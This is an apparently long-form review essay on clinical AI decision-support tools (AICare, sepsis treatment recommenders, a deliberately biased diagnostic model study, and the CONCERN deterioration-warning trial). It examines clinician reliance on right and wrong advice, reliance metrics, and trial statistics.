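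Zhu and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to AICare's explanations, which let participants check the evidence behind a forecast and confirm their own reasoning. Research on skin cancer has found mixed results on whether explanations also improve accuracy. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians more confident than plain AI did, but no more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations improved the accuracy of 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points over plain AI. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy, but researchers have to measure whether they do.

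Researchers also need a sensible way to compare confidence with accuracy. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) converts confidence to a scale from 0 to 1, scores each answer as 0 (wrong) or 1 (right), and averages the gaps between the two. This measure can make an overconfident doctor look better calibrated. Suppose a doctor is right about three of five patients. If her confidence is always 0.5, her average gap is 0.5. If her confidence is always 1, the average gap falls to 0.4, even though she is now certain about two wrong answers.

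*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a study of radiologists, uses net confidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. The same doctor's net confidence would rise from −0.1 to 0.4, correctly showing that she has become overconfident.

Net confidence was close to zero in both conditions for the eight participants in Xuzhou, which is reassuring. Their average confidence rose from 3.63 to 3.90 out of 5, or from 0.66 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.73. However, the calculation treats a rating of 4 as a 75% chance of being right, and participants may not have meant that. The averages also can't show whether any individual doctor was most confident when wrong.

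The other eight participants are the greater concern because their average confidence rose twice as much as in Xuzhou, from about 2.95 to 3.53, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy. About two-thirds of the overall rise in confidence therefore came from people whose judgements readers can't check. The researchers recorded confidence for every patient, so they could still publish average confidence separately for right and wrong judgements in all three departments.

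### Seniors who checked and juniors who leaned on the tool

Zhu and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians tested AICare's forecast against the evidence, which they call "adversarial verification", while juniors used the display as a ready-made structure for building their own assessment.

The behavioural evidence comes from screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians. On average, seniors hovered over points on the risk curve 2.13 times and juniors 0.60 times. Seniors also moved more often between a patient's history and current results (1.69 times against 0.40) and paged further through the list of risk factors. Seniors took 18 seconds longer per patient with AICare than with ordinary records, while juniors took 36 seconds less.

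The interviews offer some support. A chief physician said she used AICare to check whether her own reasoning agreed with the data. Another experienced doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, wanted to look into the literature after seeing the model's emphasis on sodium. A resident said he would look at the risk curve first to judge a patient's overall risk.

The account is plausible, but three people are far too few to establish how junior clinicians behave. It is also unclear who the three were. The paper defines juniors as people with no more than five years' experience, but lists only one such participant in Xuzhou. The numbers in every table fit if the researchers also counted the hospital's two nurses as juniors, although each had 11 to 15 years' experience. If so, the comparison is largely between doctors and nurses. Nurses may use the display differently because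 their work rarely requires them to forecast a patient's death.

The order of the conditions would then matter too. Both nurses used AICare in the second half of the session, when practice would have made them faster. Counterbalancing can't cancel the practice effect in a group of three, because at least two people must have the same order.

Hovering is also ambiguous. Doctors have to hover over the curve to see exact values, so they might do it to challenge the forecast, to read a crowded chart, or out of curiosity. If senior doctors were checking the model, those who hovered most should have been better at rejecting wrong forecasts. The researchers have the recordings and the patients' outcomes, so they could test this, but with so few participants they would probably find only weak evidence.

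With AICare, seniors made six more correct judgements and the three juniors made two fewer. These counts seem to fit the idea that the tool affected the groups differently, but two more correct judgements would have erased the juniors' loss. To show a different effect, the researchers would need to test the difference between the two changes directly, and they don't report such a test.

The same problem affects the workload results. Workload fell by similar amounts in both groups, 5.8 points among juniors and 6.0 among seniors, but Zhu and colleagues write that the reduction was "particularly pronounced" among juniors. It was significant for juniors (p = .028) and not for seniors (p = .306) because the juniors' answers were more consistent. Confidence rose about three times as much among juniors (0.69) as among seniors (0.22), but only the seniors' rise was significant. Anyone who read only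 the p-values would wrongly conclude that AICare mainly reassured seniors.

Testing many small groups also produces false positives. The paper reports 16 tests of time, accuracy, workload or confidence within a department or seniority group, and two were significant. If AICare had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one significant result. This is only a rough guide, because the tests involve the same people and so aren't independent. Cîrlig and colleagues were more careful when they compared less and more experienced residents, with five in each group. They described the comparison as exploratory and drew no firm conclusions from it.

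### What the clinicians caught

The interviews gave the developers some of their most useful information. One chief physician noticed that the generated summary had flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. Another doubted the model because the high priority it gave to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, contradicted what she knew. An obstetrician questioned how the software filled in missing values. A resident pointed out that the model can't detect changes in a patient's mental state or swelling in their legs.

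The false statement in the summary could mislead a doctor, and one attentive reader was enough to find it. The researchers had instructed the language model to use only the evidence it received, but this didn't prevent the error. They now propose linking each statement in the summary to the data behind it, so that a doctor could click on a sentence about Mr Lin's poor nutrition and see the albumin results that supported it.

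Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, their reliance on old records, the crowded display and the risk of false statements in the summaries. They also warn that junior clinicians may accept a forecast without checking it and gradually lose the skill to judge patients themselves. That warning is reasonable, but they have little evidence for it, for the same reason that they have little evidence about scaffolding. A study this small also could not rule out rare but serious harm.

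AICare is already in use at the participating hospitals, and the researchers plan to study how clinicians use it over longer periods. Usage records could show whether doctors keep opening the risk curve once it is no longer new. To learn whether it improves their judgment of patients, the researchers would also need to record each doctor's assessment before she sees the forecast and compare it with the patient's outcome over the following year.

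## Whether clinicians follow right advice and reject wrong advice

The AICare researchers deliberately included some wrong forecasts but didn't report how often clinicians accepted them. Two American experiments provide better evidence on this question because they recorded clinicians' decisions as well as their opinions. In the first, 24 intensive care clinicians chose treatments for sepsis. In the second, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who were struggling to breathe, and the researchers made some of the AI's output wrong on purpose. Because the experiments concerned treatment and diagnosis, applying their results to predictions of a patient's course requires inference.

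### A recommendation for four sepsis patients

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, built the AI Clinician Explorer, which charts a sepsis patient's vital signs and laboratory results and recommends a treatment. The recommendation comes from the AI Clinician, a well-known 2018 model that the team retrained on 18,143 patients. The model assigns a patient's condition in each four-hour period to one of 750 states. The 25 possible treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). For each state, the model uses past patients' survival to estimate how well each treatment would turn out in the long run, and it recommends the one with the highest estimate.

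Each clinician assessed four real, anonymised patients over Zoom while thinking aloud, with a different display for each patient:

- no AI
- the recommendation as text
- the text and a chart of the five measurements that most influenced the patient's assigned state
- the text and a chart ranking five possible treatments, coloured by how often past clinicians had used them

Participants saw the patients in random order but always saw the displays in the order above. For fluid and for vasopressors, they chose to start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. They also rated their confidence, the difficulty of the case and the usefulness of the AI from 1 to 7.

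Participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful when they saw the chart of influential measurements than when they saw only text. But neither this chart nor the other one tested noticeably changed how often they followed the advice. They chose the recommended combination in about 42% of decisions (roughly 10 of 24) with each of the three AI displays, compared with 8 of 24 without seeing the recommendation.

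Participants also found patients harder to treat when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no AI. The extra information may have given them more to consider, but they may also have been tired, because they always saw that display last.

### Four ways of responding

One patient, whom the researchers named Loretta Sturtevant, was 39 and had type 1 diabetes and poor kidney function. The model recommended more fluid and a vasopressor, but most of the senior doctors who saw her without the AI chose fluid alone. The researchers used the recordings to sort the participants into four groups, and her case shows how each group might respond.

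Seven participants ignored the advice. A doctor in this group would give Ms Sturtevant fluid because the doctor had already planned to. One of the seven said the recommendation made them think more about vasopressors, but they kept to their own plan.

The largest group, with 12 participants, did what the researchers call negotiation, accepting some parts of a recommendation and rejecting, changing or delaying others. A negotiating doctor might give Ms Sturtevant fluid now and add the vasopressor in two hours if her blood pressure hasn't responded. One participant proposed this kind of delay for a small vasopressor dose. Others agreed with a treatment but disputed the amount. Even in this group, half of the decisions made with the AI showed no influence from it.

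Three participants took either the whole recommendation or none of it, depending on how sure they were. Such a doctor would give Ms Sturtevant both recommended treatments if unsure about her case, and would otherwise follow their own plan. One participant felt ambivalent about a patient and decided, "We can do what the AI recommends", but confidently dismissed the vasopressor dose it recommended for another patient.

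The last two participants accepted at least part of every recommendation. Both were attending physicians, the most senior grade in the study, so inexperience doesn't explain their response. Such a doctor might give Ms Sturtevant both treatments because the advice came from data on many patients. The paper calls this group "Rely" in its introduction and "Trust" in its results, although the behaviour it describes is reliance.

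### What an agreement rate misses

Suppose four doctors see Ms Sturtevant and the same recommendation.

| Doctor | Plan before the advice | Final decision | Matches the advice? | Did the advice change the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fluid | Fluid | No | No |
| B | Fluid | Fluid now, vasopressor later if needed | No | Yes |
| C | Fluid | Fluid and vasopressor | Yes | Yes |
| D | Fluid and vasopressor | Fluid and vasopressor | Yes | No |

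The agreement rate is 50%, and the advice also changed half of the plans, but the two doctors who agreed with the advice are not the same two whose plans it changed. The rate counts doctor D as a follower, although she would have done the same without the software. It groups doctor B, whose plan changed because of the advice, with doctor A, who ignored it.

Many decisions in the study were probably like doctor D's. For two of the four patients, the model recommended what most of the senior doctors chose without it, so agreeing with the model on those patients is poor evidence that a doctor relied on it.

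The researchers also couldn't tell whether participants were right to accept or reject the advice. They had picked moments when the model disagreed with what clinicians had usually done for similar patients, and nobody knows which treatment would have been best.

### A model trained to be biased

The second experiment used questions with correct answers. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in December 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the main results. In a web survey, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states read vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants made three separate judgements: whether the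 patient had pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Each participant saw nine vignettes. The first two had no AI output. The next six came with a model's predictions, three of them from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

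The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Each explanation was a heatmap on the X-ray that marked the areas the model had used. For a biased model, it highlighted irrelevant features, such as signs of low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

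Participants were right in 73% of their judgements without AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions lowered participants' accuracy much more than standard predictions raised it. The loss was 11.3 points, or about one extra error per person across the nine judgements each made with biased predictions. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that participants more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have, which could lead to a real patient being treated for the wrong illness.

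These figures suggest that the benefit would roughly cancel out if 80% of a model's predictions were like the standard ones and 20% like the biased ones. Clinicians without explanations would gain 0.8 × 2.9 = 2.3 points of accuracy and lose 0.2 × 11.3 = 2.3 points. A larger share of biased predictions would make them less accurate overall. This estimate assumes that gains and losses add up and that every error matters equally, which is rarely true in medicine.

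Explanations recovered only about two of the lost points, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not significant. The clinicians may not have known how to interpret a heatmap, and radiologists might have done better. But explanations also added little in an experiment with brain specialists. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with AI predictions and finally with explanations too. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and then to 88.5% with the explanations, but the second gain wasn't significant.

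Explanations therefore seem to improve clinicians' opinions of a tool more reliably than they improve clinicians' decisions. If a developer asks only whether an explanation is helpful, clinicians could easily say yes even if it doesn't protect patients from wrong output.

### Two error rates from 100 decisions

Jabbour's participants, like AICare's, never judged the same patient both with and without the AI, so researchers can't tell from the fall in accuracy how often participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one. To measure that, they need the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice, the clinician's final answer and the correct answer.

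*Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines two rates, which count only decisions where the user's first answer differed from the advice:

over-reliance = switches to wrong advice / all wrong advice the user first disagreed with

under-reliance = refusals to switch to right advice / all right advice the user first disagreed with

Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 100 patients will develop sepsis within four hours. She answers yes or no, sees a yes-or-no forecast, and answers again. She never changes an answer that matches the forecast.

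| Forecast | First answer agreed | Disagreed, then switched | Disagreed, did not switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 15 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong | 10 | 8 | 12 | 30 |

She initially disagreed with 20 wrong forecasts and switched to 8 of them, so her over-reliance is 8/20 = 40%. She initially disagreed with 25 right forecasts and kept her own answer in 10 of those cases, so her under-reliance is 10/25 = 40%.

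*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance and under-reliance more broadly, without regard to the user's first answer. Under these definitions, the doctor's over-reliance is 60%, because she accepted 18 of the 30 wrong forecasts, and her under-reliance is 14%, because she rejected 10 of the 70 right ones. The same 100 decisions now make her look much too willing to follow the software.

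The two pairs of rates differ because the second includes forecasts she already agreed with. In ten cases, she and the model made the same mistake independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the first decision and the advice agree. The second pair is still useful for measuring how often wrong forecasts end in wrong decisions, but the first is better for measuring what the advice changed.

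Neither pair shows whether the tool helped overall. The doctor's first answers were right for 65 patients (45 + 20) and her final answers for 72 (45 + 15 + 12). She improved despite the 40% error rates because the model was right more often than wrong when she and the model disagreed.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its experiment used only correct advice, so it couldn't measure over-reliance. But if too many recommendations are wrong, participants may stop trusting the system altogether. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an emergency care experiment that balanced these two problems by making a simulated system right 75% of the time. Each participant saw six recommendations, with only one or two wrong on average, so this kind of experiment needs many participants.

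### Why a trust score can't replace these rates

AICare's average trust score of 5.18 out of 7 doesn't measure how often clinicians followed wrong forecasts, because a trust questionnaire doesn't record which forecasts were wrong.

Clinicians can rate wrong advice as less trustworthy and still accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, ten with correct recommendations and 11 with incorrect ones. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct. They rated incorrect recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors.

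Yet they accepted 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). These rates are of the broader kind, because participants gave no first answer. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the figures may slightly understate participants' willingness to accept advice.

A nurse might rate her trust in good advice at 5.5 and in bad advice at 4.7, but accept any advice she rates above 4. Researchers who saw only her ratings would correctly conclude that she could tell the two apart, but miss that she accepted both.

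Rankings have a similar weakness. In Yan, Fang and colleagues' *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), three physicians ranked the answers of three AI models to 315 exam-style cases. The researchers counted a wrong answer in first place as over-reliance. But the physicians had to rank all three answers, so when all three were wrong, a wrong answer had to come first, even one a physician might reject in practice.

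### Poor advice that may still help

The 2023 study by Sivaraman's team had no correct answers against which to judge clinicians' decisions. To address this, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked five experienced intensive care physicians to rate every treatment option for six complex sepsis cases. They counted the highest-rated options for each case as optimal. They then asked 228 other physicians to treat four to six of these patients each, with AI advice for all but one.

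The advice came from a newer model that finds similar past patients and compares how many died under each treatment. On old records, its recommendations seemed better than clinicians' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive one of three forms of advice.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
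|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their advantage over physicians without AI could be due to chance (p = .077), so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped.

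To see how physicians used the recommendation, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which looks like over-reliance. But when the recommendation was poor, physicians also chose a treatment one step away from it on the grid more often (38.8%, compared with 25.5% without AI), and these neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away.

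Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that a surprising recommendation makes physicians reconsider the patient. This is plausible and fits the negotiation the team saw in 2023, but only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder. Moving towards the recommendation would have made decisions worse if the best treatment had been on the other side of the grid, and six cases are too few to show how often that happens.

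The usual measures of over-reliance would not detect adaptation, because they count a physician who chooses an option one step away from a bad recommendation as having rejected it. When a treatment has many options, researchers should rate the quality of each final decision as well as whether it matches the advice.

### Experience helps, but not enough

Other recent evidence is less reassuring about whether clinicians reject wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

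| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers resisted it better than the others but still misread more than half of the mammograms. This is much stronger evidence about experience than AICare's comparison of seniors with three juniors. It also means that developers who see a senior expert handle a tool well in a case study may overestimate how well junior colleagues will cope with its errors.

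An experiment with chest X-rays seems to contradict these results. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that clinicians were right about 25% of the time both when the AI was wrong and when they worked without AI, and concludes that they didn't rely heavily on wrong predictions. But their accuracy without AI was already so low that wrong predictions could not have reduced it much. Some clinicians may also have replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's, which would not change their score.

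### From diagnoses to forecasts

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that users typically seek the most AI help with prognostic tasks, which involve predictions, as opposed to diagnostic tasks, which have verifiable conclusions about the past or present. This may be because the future is more uncertain and depends on factors missing from the data. However, only 12 of the 41 papers reviewed tested the experts for whom the systems were designed, so the pattern may not hold for doctors.

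One experiment suggests that using a forecast to revise a prognosis and acting on it may be separate steps. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues used randomised vignettes to test whether predictions of death helped clinicians. The predictions made clinicians' own prognoses more accurate but didn't change their key decisions about referring patients to palliative care or discussing future care with them.

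Mr Lin's doctor might similarly raise her estimate of his risk of death from 30% to 60% after seeing AICare's curve, but leave his treatment unchanged. That could be under-reliance on the forecast, or she might have a good reason, such as knowing that Mr Lin doesn't want more treatment. Researchers therefore need to record both her estimate and her decision.

Deliberately wrong forecasts are also harder to create than deliberately wrong diagnoses. A model that rules out heart failure in a patient who has it is wrong, but a forecast that Mr Lin has a 60% risk of dying isn't wrong just because he survives. Researchers could distort a well-tested forecast, for instance by showing 10% for patients whose true risk is close to 60%, and measure how far clinicians' estimates move towards the false number.

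### Patients on a screen

All these experiments leave out information a doctor would have at the bedside. In the 2023 sepsis study, 11 of the 24 participants wanted to examine the patient further, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. One said this would give them better data than the algorithm had. Participants' decisions also put no patient at risk, so they may have checked the advice less carefully than they would on a ward.

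Vignettes also end too early to show what follows from a clinician's decision. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that wrong advice could still lead a clinician to run a test or arrange an early follow-up, which might improve the outcome. In Jabbour's survey, a participant who accepted a false diagnosis of pneumonia could not see the next day's results and change her mind, so the survey may have exaggerated the harm from wrong advice. But errors can also be more likely on a ward, where a tired doctor with 20 patients has less time to question a prediction than someone filling in a survey at home.

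For these reasons, hospitals shouldn't expect exactly a 50% over-reliance rate or an 11.3-point loss in real care. Comparisons within an experiment are more dependable, because the same bedside information was missing whether the advice was right or wrong. Researchers can't ethically plant wrong predictions in real patients' care, so they need simulations to study how clinicians respond to them.

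A simulation can be much more realistic than a web survey. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, placed physicians in a mock intensive care ward with a patient mannequin, a data chart, an AI display and an experimenter playing the nurse. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes such sessions, in which physicians examined six simulated sepsis patients and received safe or unsafe recommendations. The researchers first piloted the cases on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Physicians in these simulations can examine the patient and talk to the nurse before prescribing, but they know that nobody will be harmed.

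## A deterioration warning tested in a randomised trial

The developers of CONCERN, a warning system for hospital patients, tested whether patients do better when clinicians can see its forecasts. They designed it with nurses and physicians, tested a prototype in simulations, and then compared 37 hospital units that had CONCERN with 37 that didn't. Fewer patients died on the units with CONCERN, but the way the team counted deaths makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

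CONCERN estimates every hour whether an adult in hospital will deteriorate within the next 24 hours. Deterioration here means death, cardiac arrest, sepsis or an unplanned move to intensive care. The name stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), because the model searches the record for signs that a nurse is worried.

### What a nurse's extra checks reveal

Mr Reyes, an invented patient, is on an ordinary ward with pneumonia. Ward policy is to check vital signs every six hours. His nurse notices that he is paler than yesterday and a little slow to answer, so she starts checking every two hours. All his readings are normal, so his Modified Early Warning Score, a common tool that gives points for abnormal vital signs, stays low. CONCERN uses the number and timing of the readings instead of their values, and Mr Reyes now has three times as many as the policy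 requires.

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) report in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition rather than through routine measurements. Worried nurses rarely write "I am worried" in a form that a computer can find, but they do act differently. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti (2024) describes a nurse who withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is near 60 when it is usually near 90. The model counts withheld doses, as well as extra doses of drugs that nurses give only when needed.

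Nurses' comments predict deterioration for a different reason. If Mr Reyes's nurse keeps turning up his oxygen, his blood oxygen level may stay at 95% while his lungs get worse, and a doctor who glances at the chart will see a normal number. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) reports that nurses type comments beside such readings to alert physicians that the patient is being given more oxygen. Nurses gave this explanation after the developers had found that the comments predicted deterioration.

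CONCERN's warnings therefore mostly reflect what someone on the team already suspects. The Epic sepsis model's warnings did too, but they went to the same doctors whose antibiotic orders the model had used. CONCERN's warnings pass a nurse's suspicion on to physicians, who rarely read nurses' comments.

Extra documentation can also have harmless causes. A physician interviewed during the trial recalled a patient whom CONCERN had rated yellow, its middle level of risk, only because other aspects of the patient's care required frequent entries.

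### What the team sees

Nurses, physicians and physician assistants see a coloured circle beside each name on the patient list that opens when they log in. Green means low risk, yellow increased risk and red high risk. Double-clicking the circle opens a screen showing the factors behind the score, a trend line covering up to 72 hours and how the patient compares with others in the hospital. CONCERN doesn't interrupt anyone or recommend an action.

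Mr Reyes's doctor might see that his circle has turned yellow, open the screen and find that the nurse has been checking on him unusually often. The doctor could then visit him or ask the nurse why. She could also do nothing, because the hospitals in the trial kept their existing policies on when to escalate care.

### What the early expert work contributed

Much of this design came from clinicians. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describe design sessions and focus groups in which clinicians said they didn't want alarms that interrupt them. The developers chose silent circles and limited how many patients could be yellow or red at once, since a ward full of yellow circles would soon mean nothing. (Their protocol gives the limit for yellow as 20–25% of patients in one place and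 10% in another.)

Focus groups also wanted a model they could understand, and the developers gave this as one reason for choosing logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. But the trial report describes a more complex model built from many decision trees, so it is unclear how much the focus groups' preference influenced the final version.

The team then ran six simulation sessions in 2020 with 17 nurses, 12 of them in a single group, as Kang, Rossetti and colleagues describe in *Designing and testing clinical simulations of an early warning system*. Each session followed one mock patient, who was stable at first and had a green circle. Eighteen hours later her circle was yellow and she said something was wrong, although her vital signs were still normal. In five of the six sessions, nurses said they would contact the doctor or the rest of the team.

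Kang and colleagues conclude that the colour change made nurses watch the patient more closely, as intended. But the patient had also complained, which would lead any good nurse to check on her, and in two sessions the nurses cited her words as their reason for thinking she was declining. To isolate the circle's effect, the team could have given half the nurses the same complaint with a green circle.

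The sessions were more useful for finding practical problems. Nurses asked for changes to the display, and the developers added a mark that appears when a patient's colour on the display has recently changed. Nurses also warned that repeated false alarms would destroy their trust, however good the software became. In related simulations that included six physicians, some participants said that nurses may enter several readings at once, hours after taking them, which would delay the score.

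None of this work could show whether the warning would reduce deaths. It was also a poor guide to one of the trial's main results. The team's protocol listed fewer unplanned transfers to intensive care as a hoped-for benefit, but these transfers increased in the trial.

### Where the 42 hours come from

The best-known claim about CONCERN, that it detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores, comes from an analysis of old records that preceded the trial. In that analysis, a red CONCERN score distinguished patients who would deteriorate 48 hours later about as well as a high score on two standard tools distinguished those who would deteriorate 6 hours later, a difference of 42 hours. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents a lead of nearly two days as a finding of the trial.

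The two standard tools use only physiological measurements, and the analysis doesn't cover when the nurse, or a doctor she had phoned, first became worried, so it doesn't show that doctors learn about each patient 42 hours sooner. It also tested CONCERN version 2.0, while the trial used version 1.5.

### Why the team randomised hospital units

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. The trial took place in two health systems in the north-eastern United States, each with one academic medical centre and one community hospital. A computer randomly assigned 74 units, including ordinary wards and intensive care units, to CONCERN or usual care. Each system ran the trial for a year, but because of the pandemic one started in October 2020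 and the other in October 2021.

If the team had randomised patients instead, Mr Reyes might have had a coloured circle and the woman in the next bed none, with the same nurses and doctors looking after both. If those clinicians learned from CONCERN to ask about a patient whom a nurse was checking often, they would probably start doing so for her too. Her care would improve along with his, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. Randomising clinicians would cause a similar problem because several of them share each patient. Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups to the same treatment, so everyone on a ward can use the tool as a team.

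The separation was still imperfect because doctors work on several units and patients move between units. The researchers divided each stay into 12-hour shifts and assigned a death to the unit where the patient had spent most of the shift in which they died. If Mr Reyes spent five days on a CONCERN ward, moved to a usual-care ward and died there a day later, his death would be counted under usual care.

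### How many patients the question needs

In the trial, 0.95% of patients in usual care died and 0.55% of those with CONCERN did. Researchers can calculate how many patients they would need to detect such a difference. For each group, the number is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. With p₁ = 0.0095 and p₂ = 0.0055:

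n = 7.84 × 0.01488 / 0.000016 ≈ 7,300

Even with 14,600 patients, the researchers would expect only about 69 deaths in one group and 40 in the other. Trials of rare outcomes must be large because most patients survive whatever tool their doctors use. If CONCERN lowered the death rate only from 0.95% to 0.85%, the trial would need about 140,000 patients in each group to detect the difference.

These figures assume that researchers randomise patients one by one. Patients on the same unit share staff, habits and often similar illnesses, so 800 patients from one unit provide less information than 800 from many. The standard adjustment multiplies the sample by:

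1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ measures how alike patients on the same unit are, from 0 (no more alike than patients on different units) to 1 (identical). The trial analysed 60,893 hospital stays, or about 823 per unit. If ρ is just 0.001, the multiplier is 1.82 and each group needs about 13,300 stays. If ρ is 0.005, it is 5.11 and each group needs about 37,300, more than either group in the trial had. This is a rough guide, since real units differ in size and patients move, but it shows why a trial with 60,893 stays is less excessive than it looks.

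### Fewer deaths and more transfers

The main results are below. The last column adjusts for age, sex, race, ethnicity, other illnesses and health system. For every outcome except length of stay, it also adjusts for time in intensive care.

| Outcome | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower risk |
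| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 11.2% shorter, as reported |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher risk |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | Not significant |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death runs from 22% to 47%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarised the trial for clinicians, puts the benefit at one death prevented for every 250 patients. Readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly.

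The 11.2% reduction in length of stay seems to be a mistake. The researchers report an adjusted ratio of 0.914, which is a reduction of 8.6%, and the average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours give the same figure. Patients still went home more than half a day sooner on average.

The rise in transfers could be good or bad. An unplanned transfer may mean that a ward failed to prevent a crisis, which is presumably why the researchers hoped for fewer in their protocol. It may also mean that doctors acted before a crisis. Rossetti and colleagues now favour the second explanation and cite research linking early transfer to better survival. The fall in deaths supports this explanation, but they adopted it after seeing the result. Extra transfers also use intensive care beds. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, was enthusiastic about CONCERN but thought that hospitals should increase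 their intensive care capacity before adopting it.

Randomising only 74 units also left some differences between the groups. By chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, and patients in usual care had slightly more long-term illness. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result for deaths, but it couldn't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a unit having an unusually good head nurse.

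### Which deaths the trial counted

The researchers followed each patient only until the first bad event. If Mr Reyes developed sepsis on Tuesday and died on Friday, he would count as a sepsis case, not a death. The published counts fit this rule, because in each group the deaths, the other three events and the discharges without any event add up to the total number of stays. The figures of 0.55% and 0.95% therefore leave out everyone who died after sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer.

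This matters because CONCERN increased transfers. Suppose a patient who would have died on the ward was moved to intensive care because of CONCERN and died there. The trial would record one fewer death and one more transfer, although the patient died either way.

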